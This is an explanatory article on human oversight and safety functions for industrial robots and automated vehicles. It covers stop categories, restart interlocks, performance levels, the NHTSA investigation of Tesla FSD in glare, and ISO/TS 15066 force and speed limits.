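# Human oversight of autonomous robots and vehicles: force limits, shared workspaces and loss of reliable sensing

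## What a safety interlock does and when a person takes over

Industrial robots, mobile robots and automated vehicles all have safety functions, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A typical safety function monitors a single condition (the gate is shut, nobody is within two meters, the camera image is usable) and stops the machine, slows it or calls for a person when that condition no longer holds. An interlock is the device or logic that prevents hazardous motion unless such a condition holds. Human oversight mostly covers what the safety functions leave to a person, which varies considerably between machines.

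Suppose a worker steadies a housing on a bench while a robot arm lowers a part into it, and the arm comes down on the worker's hand. The controller registers more resistance than the task should produce, and the arm stops. Then suppose a worker walks toward a much larger arm that is stacking boxes. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead of a fence, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). A scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs, and the arm slows and then halts before the worker can reach it.

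A third case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust that degrade the camera image. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether this behavior amounts to a defect.

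### Force, proximity and unreliable sensing

The hand, the approaching worker and the glare correspond to the three triggers behind most of these safety functions: force, proximity and unreliable sensing. A force limit acts after contact has begun, so the designer has to make sure that the contact is mild enough to tolerate. A proximity limit acts earlier and has to leave the machine enough distance to stop. When sensing is unreliable, there may be no hazard nearby. The road in front of a glare-blinded car may well be empty, but the car can no longer detect whether it is.

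Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of light industrial arms, describes a stop that immediately cuts power to the robot when it exceeds a safety-related limit or when the safety-related parts of its control system have a fault. A fault in the arm's own safety circuits therefore stops it in the same way as a collision would. A car at highway speed can't simply do the same, which accounts for much of the difference between oversight in factories and on roads.

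### Why the machine stops without waiting for a person

Most industrial interlocks stop the machine automatically rather than giving a person control of it, because a person would act too late. The current robot standard requires robots to have a "reduced speed" setting of no more than 250 millimeters per second, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm. If someone needs one second to notice trouble, find a button and press it, an arm moving at that speed travels another 25 centimeters before braking starts. At two meters per second, it travels two meters. The one second is an assumption, and it is probably too short for a worker who is looking elsewhere or whose hand is already under the gripper.

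A protective stop is triggered by a safety function, while an emergency stop is triggered by a person. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for factory communications, quotes the robot standard, which defines a protective stop as an interruption that lets motion cease for safeguarding purposes and retains the program logic so that a restart is easy. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes both stops for one arm. Pressing a red-button switch engages the emergency stop, and the protective stop engages when connected protective equipment activates. On other robots that equipment may be a presence-sensing device, which ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes as wired to dedicated inputs on the robot controller.

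An emergency stop is not a robot's main protection, and however reliable its hardware, it does nothing until somebody presses it. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a page from an ABB manual, calls it a complementary measure and forbids its use as a substitute for safeguarding. The default reliability requirement is also lower for an emergency stop than for a protective stop. Standards grade safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, with e the most reliable, and the IBF Solutions table gives defaults of PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop. These are minimums, and some products exceed them. Doosan rates its emergency stop at PL e, with a dangerous failure rate that works out at roughly one in 35 million hours, and its protective stop at PL d, at roughly one in 5.6 million hours.

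The two stops can also leave different amounts of work behind them. In an older ABB manual, ManualsLib's *What is an emergency stop?* describes a state that disconnects all power except the circuits for releasing the brakes by hand, and that obliges staff to go through a recovery procedure. After a protective stop, according to ABB's *What is a safety stop?*, staff need only restore power to the motors. (How abruptly a stop removes power depends on its stop category, and getting out of it depends on the reset arrangements; both need a fuller account.)

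Each of these stops is meant to bring the robot to a safe state, which the OPC Foundation defines as a defined state of the robot that is free of hazards. For an arm bolted to the floor, standing still with the brakes on usually qualifies. But if the arm has stopped on the worker's hand, standing still keeps the hand trapped. In that case, it helps that ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the part of the robot standard that covers the arm itself, has requirements for moving the robot without drive power.

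### Permission to restart, live control and remote advice

A handoff is any transfer of a decision or motion control from the machine to a person. People tend to describe every handoff with phrases like "human in the loop", which hides large differences in what the person can prevent.

In a factory, a person usually takes over after the machine has stopped, by deciding whether it can restart. A restart interlock keeps the machine stopped until someone deliberately resets it. Before doing so, the worker has to judge whether it is safe, which includes checking that nobody is still inside the cell, that any dropped part is out of the way, and that the cause of the stop is gone. This task suits a person because there is time to walk around the cell, look inside and fetch a colleague. However, someone who only approves restarts can prevent further injuries after a stop, but not an injury that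 happens before it.

Live control is a different job, in which a person directs a machine that is moving or about to move. A technician who programs a robot arm does this with a hand-held control unit, and a worker can also lead some arms directly with a guiding device. In both cases, the interlocks around the person stay active. Some designs include an enabling device, a switch that permits motion only while the person holds it in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard in alarm triggers a protective stop. A driver who takes over from an automated car has no such safeguard, because the car is already moving at traffic speed and letting go of the wheel makes matters worse. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes in real time, is also live control, but it depends on a communication link that can fail.

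A person can also advise a driverless vehicle from a distance, which is usually called remote assistance. When the vehicle cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to the person, who answers it or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), that year's revision of the driving levels added terms for remote support. The remote adviser does not work the brakes, and no one should rely on them to prevent a collision two seconds away. The arrangement makes sense only if the vehicle can keep itself and others safe while it waits for an answer.

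### Who must respond when a car cannot continue

Stopping is a less safe fallback for a car on a highway than for a bolted robot arm, because the stopped car is still in the path of other traffic. Designers therefore have to decide in advance who acts when the automation reaches its limits, and the levels of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International mostly record that decision.

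The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, for which an automated system is designed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears or the highway is about to end, the car is leaving its ODD even though nothing has broken. A snowstorm can also take a car outside its ODD.

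ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which is technically equivalent to the SAE document, defines levels of automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Level 2 is the highest level at which a driver must supervise the driving. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is engaged.

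| Level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who must respond when it cannot continue | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial | The system steers, accelerates and brakes; the driver watches the road and does the rest | The driver, at once, whether or not a warning comes | Some cars brake to a stop, but the level does not depend on it |
| 3, conditional | The ADS, within its ODD | A person who stays ready to drive, normally after a takeover request | The vehicle may stop in its lane |
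| 4, high | The ADS, within its ODD | The ADS | The ADS brings the vehicle to a stop by itself |

In one of ISO's examples, a Level 3 system loses a radar sensor and can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. It issues what ISO calls a "request to intervene" and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the person gets ready to take over. The person also has to act on other cues. In another example, a tire bursts, and the person is supposed to feel from the car's behavior that something is wrong and take over. The person may therefore stop watching the road but evidently has to stay awake. If the person goes too long without responding, the vehicle makes a controlled stop in its current path, which ISO calls a "failure mitigation strategy."

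At Level 4, the system may offer control to a person in the driver's seat, but it must be able to manage without one. ISO also allows designs that prevent the person from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. Human takeover is therefore not the right remedy for every automation problem.

The glare crashes belong at the other end of the table. Tesla labels FSD a partial driving automation system, as NHTSA (2024) noted when it opened its investigation, so the taxonomy makes the driver responsible for noticing that the sun is in the cameras. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, says that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that it was up to them to intervene. The agency treats the missing warning as an alleged defect in the car, even though the driver had the duty to supervise. These positions are consistent because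 ISO assigns roles according to how a system is designed, and says expressly that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. A level therefore specifies who is responsible for a task, but it isn't evidence that the person is doing it or that the car makes it feasible.

### Minimal risk maneuver and minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, a minimal risk maneuver is the driving it does by itself to reach a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, shows how much the result depends on circumstances. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance)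 might halt on the spot because it could not sense what was ahead if it kept moving.

A stop of this kind is only one way to deal with a failure. ISO's broader term, "fallback", also covers a person taking the wheel and driving on. In ISO's example, a Level 3 car meets a crash scene in a traffic jam, and the person steers around the wreckage and carries on without the car reaching a minimal risk condition. Some Level 3 cars can also reach that condition unaided when there is a clear shoulder next to them. They are still Level 3, because a Level 4 system must be able to do this whenever the need arises within the conditions it was designed for.

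The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a lower risk than its definitions require. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June of that year, BSI had changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk, and later versions have kept the weaker claim. A robot's safe state, by contrast, is supposed to be free of hazards. A car stopped in a live lane plainly is not, and an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society disputes whether such a stop should always count as a minimal risk condition.

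### The main documents

Four documents supply most of this vocabulary:

- ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for the finished application and its cell.
- ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, dealt with robots that share space with people and is the usual reference for limits on contact force and pressure.
- ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety-related control systems, including the performance levels.
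- SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation and the terms that go with them.

Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard as the first major revision since 2011. The new edition absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, mainly into the part on applications, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). That part deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, the same arm might carry a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues, two payloads ISO mentions, and a person working beside it would need different protection in each case.

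ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. Its part on the robot itself does not cover the hazards that arise when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. J3016 applies on public roads, but it is a vocabulary whose use is voluntary. A manufacturer can correctly describe a feature as Level 2 without having shown that drivers supervise it well.

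## How a stop is triggered, held and released

ISO 10218 relies on more general machinery standards for much of what happens during a stop. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines the ways of stopping, and ISO 13849-1 defines the performance levels. The easiest way to understand both is to follow one signal through a welding cell.

The welding robot's cell has a fence and one doorway, with a light curtain (a row of infrared beams between two posts) across it. A worker walks in to pick up a dropped bracket and breaks the beams. The light curtain keeps two electrical outputs on while its beams are clear, and it now switches both off. Two wires carry these signals to a safety controller, which runs independently of the welding program. The controller checks the two signals against each other and tells the motor drives to stop the arm. Once the arm has slowed down,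 the controller cuts the power that lets the motors produce torque. Electric current holds the brakes open against springs, so the springs clamp the brakes when the current stops.

In this kind of circuit, the robot stops whenever the signal is lost, so a cut cable or a failed sensor stops it just as the worker's leg does. The welding program plays no part in the stop and cannot prevent it.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

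IEC 60204-1 distinguishes stops by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | How the motion ends | Motor power afterwards | Typical use on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the brakes stop the arm | Off | Emergency stop, or a fault in the safety system |
| 1 | The drives slow the arm under control, then power goes off | Off | Emergency stop, or a protective stop when someone enters a cell |
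| 2 | The drives slow the arm under control | On | Protective stop while someone loads a part by hand |

Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts, but the arm can leave its programmed path while the brakes stop it, and repeated hard stops wear the brakes out. Category 1 is gentler, but it needs working drives to slow the arm. Designers usually add a timer to the safety controller so that the power goes off after a set delay, even if the arm has not slowed as planned. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 because part of its purpose is to remove the power.

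A robot arm's stopping distance depends on its speed, load and reach. At a constant braking force, doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 percent of maximum speed, payload and extension, now including data for category 2 stops. This requirement applies only to robots that lack two new safety functions, which limit stopping time and stopping distance. A robot with such a function can restrict its speed so that it can always stop within the time or distance set by the installer.

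A stop can also create a hazard. An arm might halt with an engine block half lowered, or drop the block when it loses power. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends choosing random points in a task to withdraw a robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with an exit plan approved beforehand. The new ISO 10218 partly addresses this problem with a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, this stop should not accidentally release the load and is also meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

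### Monitored standstill

After a category 2 stop, the arm is still under power, and a software fault could set it moving again. In monitored standstill, the safety system guards against this by continuing to read the position sensors in the joints and cutting the power if the arm moves by more than a small tolerance.

This arrangement suits jobs where a person and a robot take turns. A worker steps up to a stationary arm, puts a part in its gripper and steps back, and the arm carries on without a restart procedure. The robot may resume by itself because the sensors cover the whole area where the worker could be. If they covered only the edge of that area, the signal could be clear while the worker was still inside.

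### The restart interlock and the reset button

In the welding cell, once the worker is through the doorway, the beams behind her are clear again and the light curtain switches its outputs back on. If the robot restarted at that point, it would move with her inside. The restart interlock prevents this by requiring a reset first. Under ISO 13849-1, the reset must not itself set the machine in motion. It only allows the controller to accept a separate start command.

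The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it has a good view of the zone. If a worker inside could reach the button, she could cancel her own protection, perhaps by leaning on it. The view matters because the sensors at the doorway can't detect someone who is already past them, so the person at the button has to check for anyone inside. Designers often make the controller respond when the button is released rather than while it is down, so that a jammed or taped-down button doesn't reset anything.

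Large cells have corners that nobody can see from the doorway. One remedy is a second button inside, next to the blind spot. The worker presses it after checking the corner, then walks out and presses the outer button within a time limit. Another is to have everyone who enters take a key or hang a personal padlock, so that the cell cannot restart until every key is returned and every padlock removed. The 2025 edition of the ISO standard covers the subject under several headings, including the prevention of trapping and protection from unexpected restart, and adds an annex on building the restart and reset functions.

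Even with these measures, safety still depends on a person's judgment. If a colleague presses reset out of habit, without looking, the protection is lost even though the circuit is working perfectly.

### Manual modes and the enabling device

Suppose the bracket fell because the robot's taught position was slightly off. A technician has to move the arm while standing close to it, which the light curtain would normally prevent. She switches the robot to manual mode, which replaces the light curtain with other protections. The arm can move at no more than 250 millimeters per second, and only while she holds an enabling device on her hand-held control unit (the teach pendant).

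Holding this three-position switch in the middle only permits motion, and the technician must press another key to move the arm. If she clenches the switch in alarm and then relaxes her grip, the switch passes back through the middle position without restoring permission. She has to let go completely and start again.

Even at this low speed, the arm travels up to 7.5 centimeters in the 0.3 seconds she might need to clench her hand. That is acceptable if she is standing to one side and watching, but not if her fingers are between the gripper and the fixture. The switch protects only the person holding it, so a second worker in the cell also needs an enabling device or has to stay out of the arm's reach.

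Some errors appear only at production speed, so the standard also allows an optional high-speed manual mode. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition allows this mode only for checking programs, not for production, and requires the three-position device.

### Hand-guided control

In hand-guided control (HGC), the worker moves the arm directly, typically to place a heavy part where judgment or feel is needed. For example, a robot carrying a car seat to the assembly line stops at a handover point and goes into monitored standstill. The worker takes hold of a guiding device near the gripper, usually fitted with an enabling device, and steers the seat into the car while the safety system limits the speed. When she lets go, the arm returns to monitored standstill, and it resumes automatic work once she has left the area.

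The worker decides where the seat goes, while the safety controller limits the arm's speed and controls whether it can move. She must also be able to see the space the arm is moving into, because a speed limit does not protect a colleague on the far side of the car.

### What a performance level promises

A stop is useful only if it works when needed. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), the standards for safety-related electronics require prescribed development methods to address systematic errors, such as design mistakes. For random faults, such as a component wearing out, they require a calculation showing that the probability of failure stays below a permitted maximum.

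Performance levels combine both. For random faults, ISO 13849-1 assigns each level a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The table also applies these ranges to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, or six million robot-hours a year across the fleet.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 60 to 600 |
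| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 18 to 60 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 to 18 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 to 6 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 to 0.6 |

At PL d, the owner of this fleet should expect one dangerous failure every two to 20 months. Doosan's protective stop, at one failure in 5.6 million hours, would produce about one a year. These figures are for a single safety function, and each robot has several. A dangerous failure means that the function would not work if called on, so someone gets hurt only if they need it before anyone discovers the fault.

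Redundancy and diagnostics are the main ways to reach the higher levels. A single-channel stop circuit whose parts fail dangerously on average once in 30 years of continuous operation (262,800 hours) has a dangerous failure rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only PL b. Adding a second channel helps because either one can stop the robot. But if one channel fails and nobody notices, the robot may run on the other alone for years.

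Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. At 90 percent coverage, one dangerous failure in ten goes undetected. For example, a relay fails dangerously if its contacts weld together and it no longer cuts the power. A monitoring contact lets the safety controller detect this at the next stop and prevent a restart.

Even perfect diagnostics leave the failures that disable both channels at once, such as overheating in the cabinet they share. If 2 percent of the failures in this example were of that kind, they would add up to 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour no matter how good the monitoring was. ISO 13849-1 therefore also looks at measures against common causes, for instance keeping the two channels' cables apart. (The standard calls its circuit architectures "categories" as well, from B to 4, and these have nothing to do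 with stop categories 0 to 2.)

The calculation doesn't account for systematic errors, such as a light curtain mounted too close to the robot or a speed limit entered incorrectly, so a circuit can meet PL d and still carry out a wrong setting.

### What ISO 10218 changed in 2025

The 2011 edition required PL d for almost every safety function on every industrial robot. The 2025 edition introduces two classes of robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 250 millimeters per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II.

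Class I robots need only PL b, while PL d remains the usual level for Class II. By the table above, the rate of dangerous failures permitted at PL b is at least three times the highest rate permitted at PL d. The argument for the lower level is that a Class I arm is too weak to do much harm even when its safety functions fail. This is reasonable for a bare arm but less so for one holding a blade, because pressure on the skin depends on the tool's shape as well as the force. The part of the standard on finished applications still covers that hazard. The relaxation will probably affect few factories, because IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to be in Class II.

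For finished applications, a designer can depart from the default performance levels after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the table of defaults informative, but ISO's table of contents lists the annex as normative, meaning part of the requirements.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who works for Universal Robots and led the committee that revised the standard, says in Machine Design that the part on the robot itself now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. She says the main change is that the new edition states requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. For example, the restart interlock and monitored standstill were already familiar in practice, and each now has its own clause.

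Some of the other changes concern who is able to command the robot:

- **Remote control.** The standard sets conditions for activating control over a network and gives priority to local control. Without that priority, someone in another building could start an arm while a technician is standing next to it.
- **Wireless pendants.** The standard requires pairing, detection of a lost signal and clear identification of the robot that the pendant controls. A technician with the wrong pendant could otherwise move a robot in the next cell.
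- **Safety settings.** The software has to generate a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings. If someone changes a speed limit, the code no longer matches the one on record.
- **Cybersecurity.** Manufacturers and installers have to assess the threat of unauthorized access. If it could lead to a safety risk, the robot's maker needs protections such as user authentication and encrypted communication.

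Using software for safety functions exposes them to network attacks. An intruder who can alter a software limit on the robot's movement can remove the protection without anyone in the cell noticing. When a fence was the main protection, an intruder on the factory network could disrupt production but couldn't remove the fence.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the extra measurement and documentation to raise engineering costs even for simple installations. Their study compares the texts of the two editions, so it provides no evidence on whether the new rules reduce injuries.

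### Why a learned control policy stays outside the safety channel

Some newer robots use a learned control policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images and joint positions into motor commands. It can cope with objects nobody programmed it to handle. But ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, warns that the behavior of machine-learned functions is difficult to explain and their performance difficult to guarantee. That makes it very hard to give the policy itself a performance level.

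The usual solution is to leave the policy network unverified and have a much simpler monitor check whether the movements it proposes stay within limits. If they don't, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. This design is called the Simplex architecture or, more generally, run-time assurance. The ISO/IEC report discusses two versions. In one, mechanisms detect trouble and switch away from the AI component. In the other, a supervision function constrains the system's behavior to safe limits.

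The monitor has to intervene while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose an arm is moving at speed *v* toward a boundary at distance *d*. It can brake with deceleration *a*, and a time *T* passes between the measurement and the start of braking. The arm can still stop in time if

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*.

With a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared and a delay of 0.1 seconds, an arm moving at 1 meter per second needs 20 centimeters to stop. At 2 meters per second, it needs 60 centimeters. The monitor leaves the network in control until the remaining distance falls to this stopping distance, then overrides it. This assumes that a separate speed limit keeps the network from accelerating the arm during the delay. The monitor's rule is a single inequality, which engineers can check exhaustively, unlike a network with millions of parameters.

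A stop function for an arm bolted to the floor requires little new design. The welding cell's safety controller already works independently of the program, and the light curtain works the same way whether a person or a training process produced that program. The simple controller can be the stop function. A stop function is much harder to design when stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a car in traffic.

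Run-time assurance covers only the hazards that the monitor can measure. Joint sensors measure the arm's position and speed, but they can't detect that the network has made the arm pick up a knife by the wrong end. A cautious boundary also interrupts the robot often, which gives the operator a reason to loosen it. The verified part loses its value if it depends on a neural network for its inputs, such as the location of the nearest person, because the safety channel then includes a learned component again.

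### Should learned perception perform a safety function?

The ISO/IEC report classifies such uses by how much the safety function depends on the AI and how far existing methods can verify the technology. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarizes both scales. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where AI is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Technology classes run from I, which existing techniques can fully handle, to III, which they cannot.

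The hydrogen study uses level D. Its AI predicts how a leak will spread to help operators understand the situation, while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. This separation lets the developers keep updating the model without touching the shutdown system, which everyone's safety depends on.

The case for going further than level D rests on the limits of conventional sensors. A floor-level laser scanner detects objects at shin height, but it cannot tell a person from a pallet, and it misses someone leaning over a table into the robot's path. NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that traditional safety methods designed for structured environments no longer work as robots leave their cages, and that "AI-driven safety is the key." Its example is Agility, which is building NVIDIA's safety platform into the human-detection system for its humanoid robot Digit. NVIDIA sells this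 platform and says it also convenes the international work on AI and functional safety, so its account is hardly neutral. The problem is still real, because where pallets and people both move around, a robot that stops for everything is nearly useless, and staff may be tempted to switch the scanner off.

The argument against using a neural network to trigger a stop is that it may fail in situations its training data did not cover. According to the ISO/IEC report, a model that has missed important cases will be wrong about them, and further training on common cases can bias it against rare but real ones. For a person detector, the rare cases might be someone crouching or carrying a large sheet of cardboard. These errors are systematic, so two identical networks would both miss the same crouching person. Duplicating the network therefore helps far less than duplicating a relay.

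Testing can't easily close the gap either. If a detector runs for *N* hours without a dangerous miss, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 3/*N* per hour, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it meets even the weakest end of PL d would take three million hours without a miss, or half a year for the fleet of 1,000 robots. The strongest end would take the fleet five years. The test conditions also have to resemble later use, and every retraining arguably restarts the count. The ISO/IEC report makes a similar point about models that keep learning in service, because their behavior moves away from what engineers originally tested.

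There is still no finished international standard for settling such cases. The 2024 document is a technical report, which offers guidance. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is still in preparation. It is supposed to contain requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional functions that guard AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and its comment period closed in April 2026.

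Until then, learned perception is most defensible where it can only add caution. A network that detects a person leaning over a table can slow the arm earlier than the scanner would. If it misses the person, the workers are no worse off than before, provided that nobody has relaxed the conventional protection in return. A false alarm mostly just reduces production. The risk is quite different when the network can override the scanner, for example by classifying an object as a pallet and letting the robot continue at full speed. Allowing such overrides would make robots much more productive in open spaces, but this is the role for which the evidence is weakest.

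## How much force a robot may exert on a person

Power and force limiting (PFL) allows a robot to touch people but keeps the contact mild. It suits jobs that a worker and a robot arm can't do while staying a safe distance apart, such as when the worker steadies a housing by hand while the arm lowers a part into it. The designer has to know how hard the arm may press or strike a person, and how fast it can move without exceeding those limits.

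ISO/TS 15066 set the first full list of maximum forces and pressures, covering 29 places on the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli from the University of Twente, reports that Annex M of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 keeps these limits unchanged. The limits depend on the kind of contact. In quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away, the limit for a hand is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. In transient contact, a short impact from which the hand can recoil, the limit is 280 newtons.

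### Where the limits come from

Germany's statutory accident insurers did most of the early work on force limits. In 2009, they published recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots, including forces that they associated with a low risk of minor injury. *Pain threshold map*, by the insurers' umbrella organization, DGUV, reports that these recommendations divided the body into 15 regions. DGUV then ran a research project with the University of Mainz to measure pain thresholds.

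Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body and reported the results in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. A jig held each person still while an algometer slowly pressed a metal block, 14 millimeters square with rounded edges, against the skin. The person ended the test when the pressure began to hurt slightly. The project used pain as its criterion because the insurers had decided to treat the collisions that still occurred with a well-designed robot "not as injuries, but as unpleasant strain events", in the words of DGUV.

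The resulting limits do not guarantee painless contact. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues report in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022) that the pressure limits for clamping correspond to the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, so three out of four people feel some pain at the limit.

They also point out that only these pressure limits come from the Mainz experiment. The force limits and impact limits are preliminary estimates from older literature. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the institute that later repeated and extended the measurements, says that no complete set of verified limits existed when the ISO committee published its specification.

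### Why an impact may be twice as hard

The Mainz experiment applied force slowly, whereas a collision begins with a force peak that lasts a fraction of a second. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one, so ISO/TS 15066 doubles the quasi-static limits for contacts shorter than half a second. The exceptions are the skull, forehead and face, where the quasi-static limit also applies to impacts.

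The factor of two is fairly accurate on average. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people, in several groups, at 28 points on the body. For clamping, they used an algometer like the one in Mainz. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at the person and raised its speed in small steps until the blow hurt slightly. With a blunt surface, the force limit for impacts averaged 1.8 times the limit for clamping. With the smaller metal block, the pressure limit for impacts averaged 2.8 times the one for clamping.

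The values vary widely around these averages, though. On the deltoid muscle of the upper arm, the impact limit was only about a fifth higher than the clamping limit (115 newtons against 97), so doubling the clamping limit there would allow too much force in an impact.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot that detects a collision and stops usually reacts too slowly to reduce the first force peak much, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before contact. ISO/TS 15066 converts each force limit into a speed limit with a simple model, in which the robot is a mass *m*ᵣ moving at speed *v*, the body part is a mass *m*ₕ at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness *k*.

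After contact, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed *u*, because the spring then stops compressing. Conservation of momentum gives

*u* = *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

The kinetic energy was ½*m*ᵣ*v*² before contact and is ½(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)*u*² at the peak. The difference works out at ½*mv*², where

*m* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).

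The spring now stores this energy. A spring under a force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*), so setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed for a force limit *F*:

*v* = *F*/√(*km*).

The specification reaches the same result by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. Real collisions involve some bouncing, which has led to doubts about the formula. Zanella and colleagues answer that the assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

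The specification defines the robot's mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram payload counts as 10 kilograms. The table applies the formula to this arm. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in a paper also titled *ISO/TS 15066*, quote the specification's values for the hand and back.

| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Combined mass *m* | Highest speed |
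|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Back, free to move | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 8 kg | 0.8 m/s |
| Clamped hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Immovable | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |

The free hand allows the highest speed because it is so light that the robot arm knocks it aside before the tissue compresses much. For the same reason, the robot's mass hardly matters here. Doubling it to 20 kilograms would lower the permissible speed by less than 2 percent.

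A clamped hand can't move aside, so its tissue has to absorb all of the arm's kinetic energy. The lower force limit halves the permissible speed, and the hand's inability to recoil reduces it by a further factor of slightly more than four. In this case a heavier arm does have to move more slowly, and at 20 kilograms the permissible speed would fall to 0.11 meters per second. These limits apply to the worker who steadies a housing on a bench if the descending part can trap her hand.

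### When pressure is the stricter limit

A robot's contact with a person must stay below both a force limit and a pressure limit. For the face, these are 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimeter, according to *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*. The force limit is stricter for contact areas larger than 0.59 square centimeters (65 divided by 110), and the pressure limit is stricter for smaller areas.

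If the arm holds a screwdriver with a tip of 6 by 0.5 millimeters, or 0.03 square centimeters, the pressure limit allows only 3.3 newtons, about a twentieth of the force limit. The permissible speed is proportional to the force, so it falls by the same factor and becomes too slow for almost any job. Designers therefore have to cover such a tool, point it away from people or retract it while the arm moves. ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contacts and says that sharp ones should not happen.

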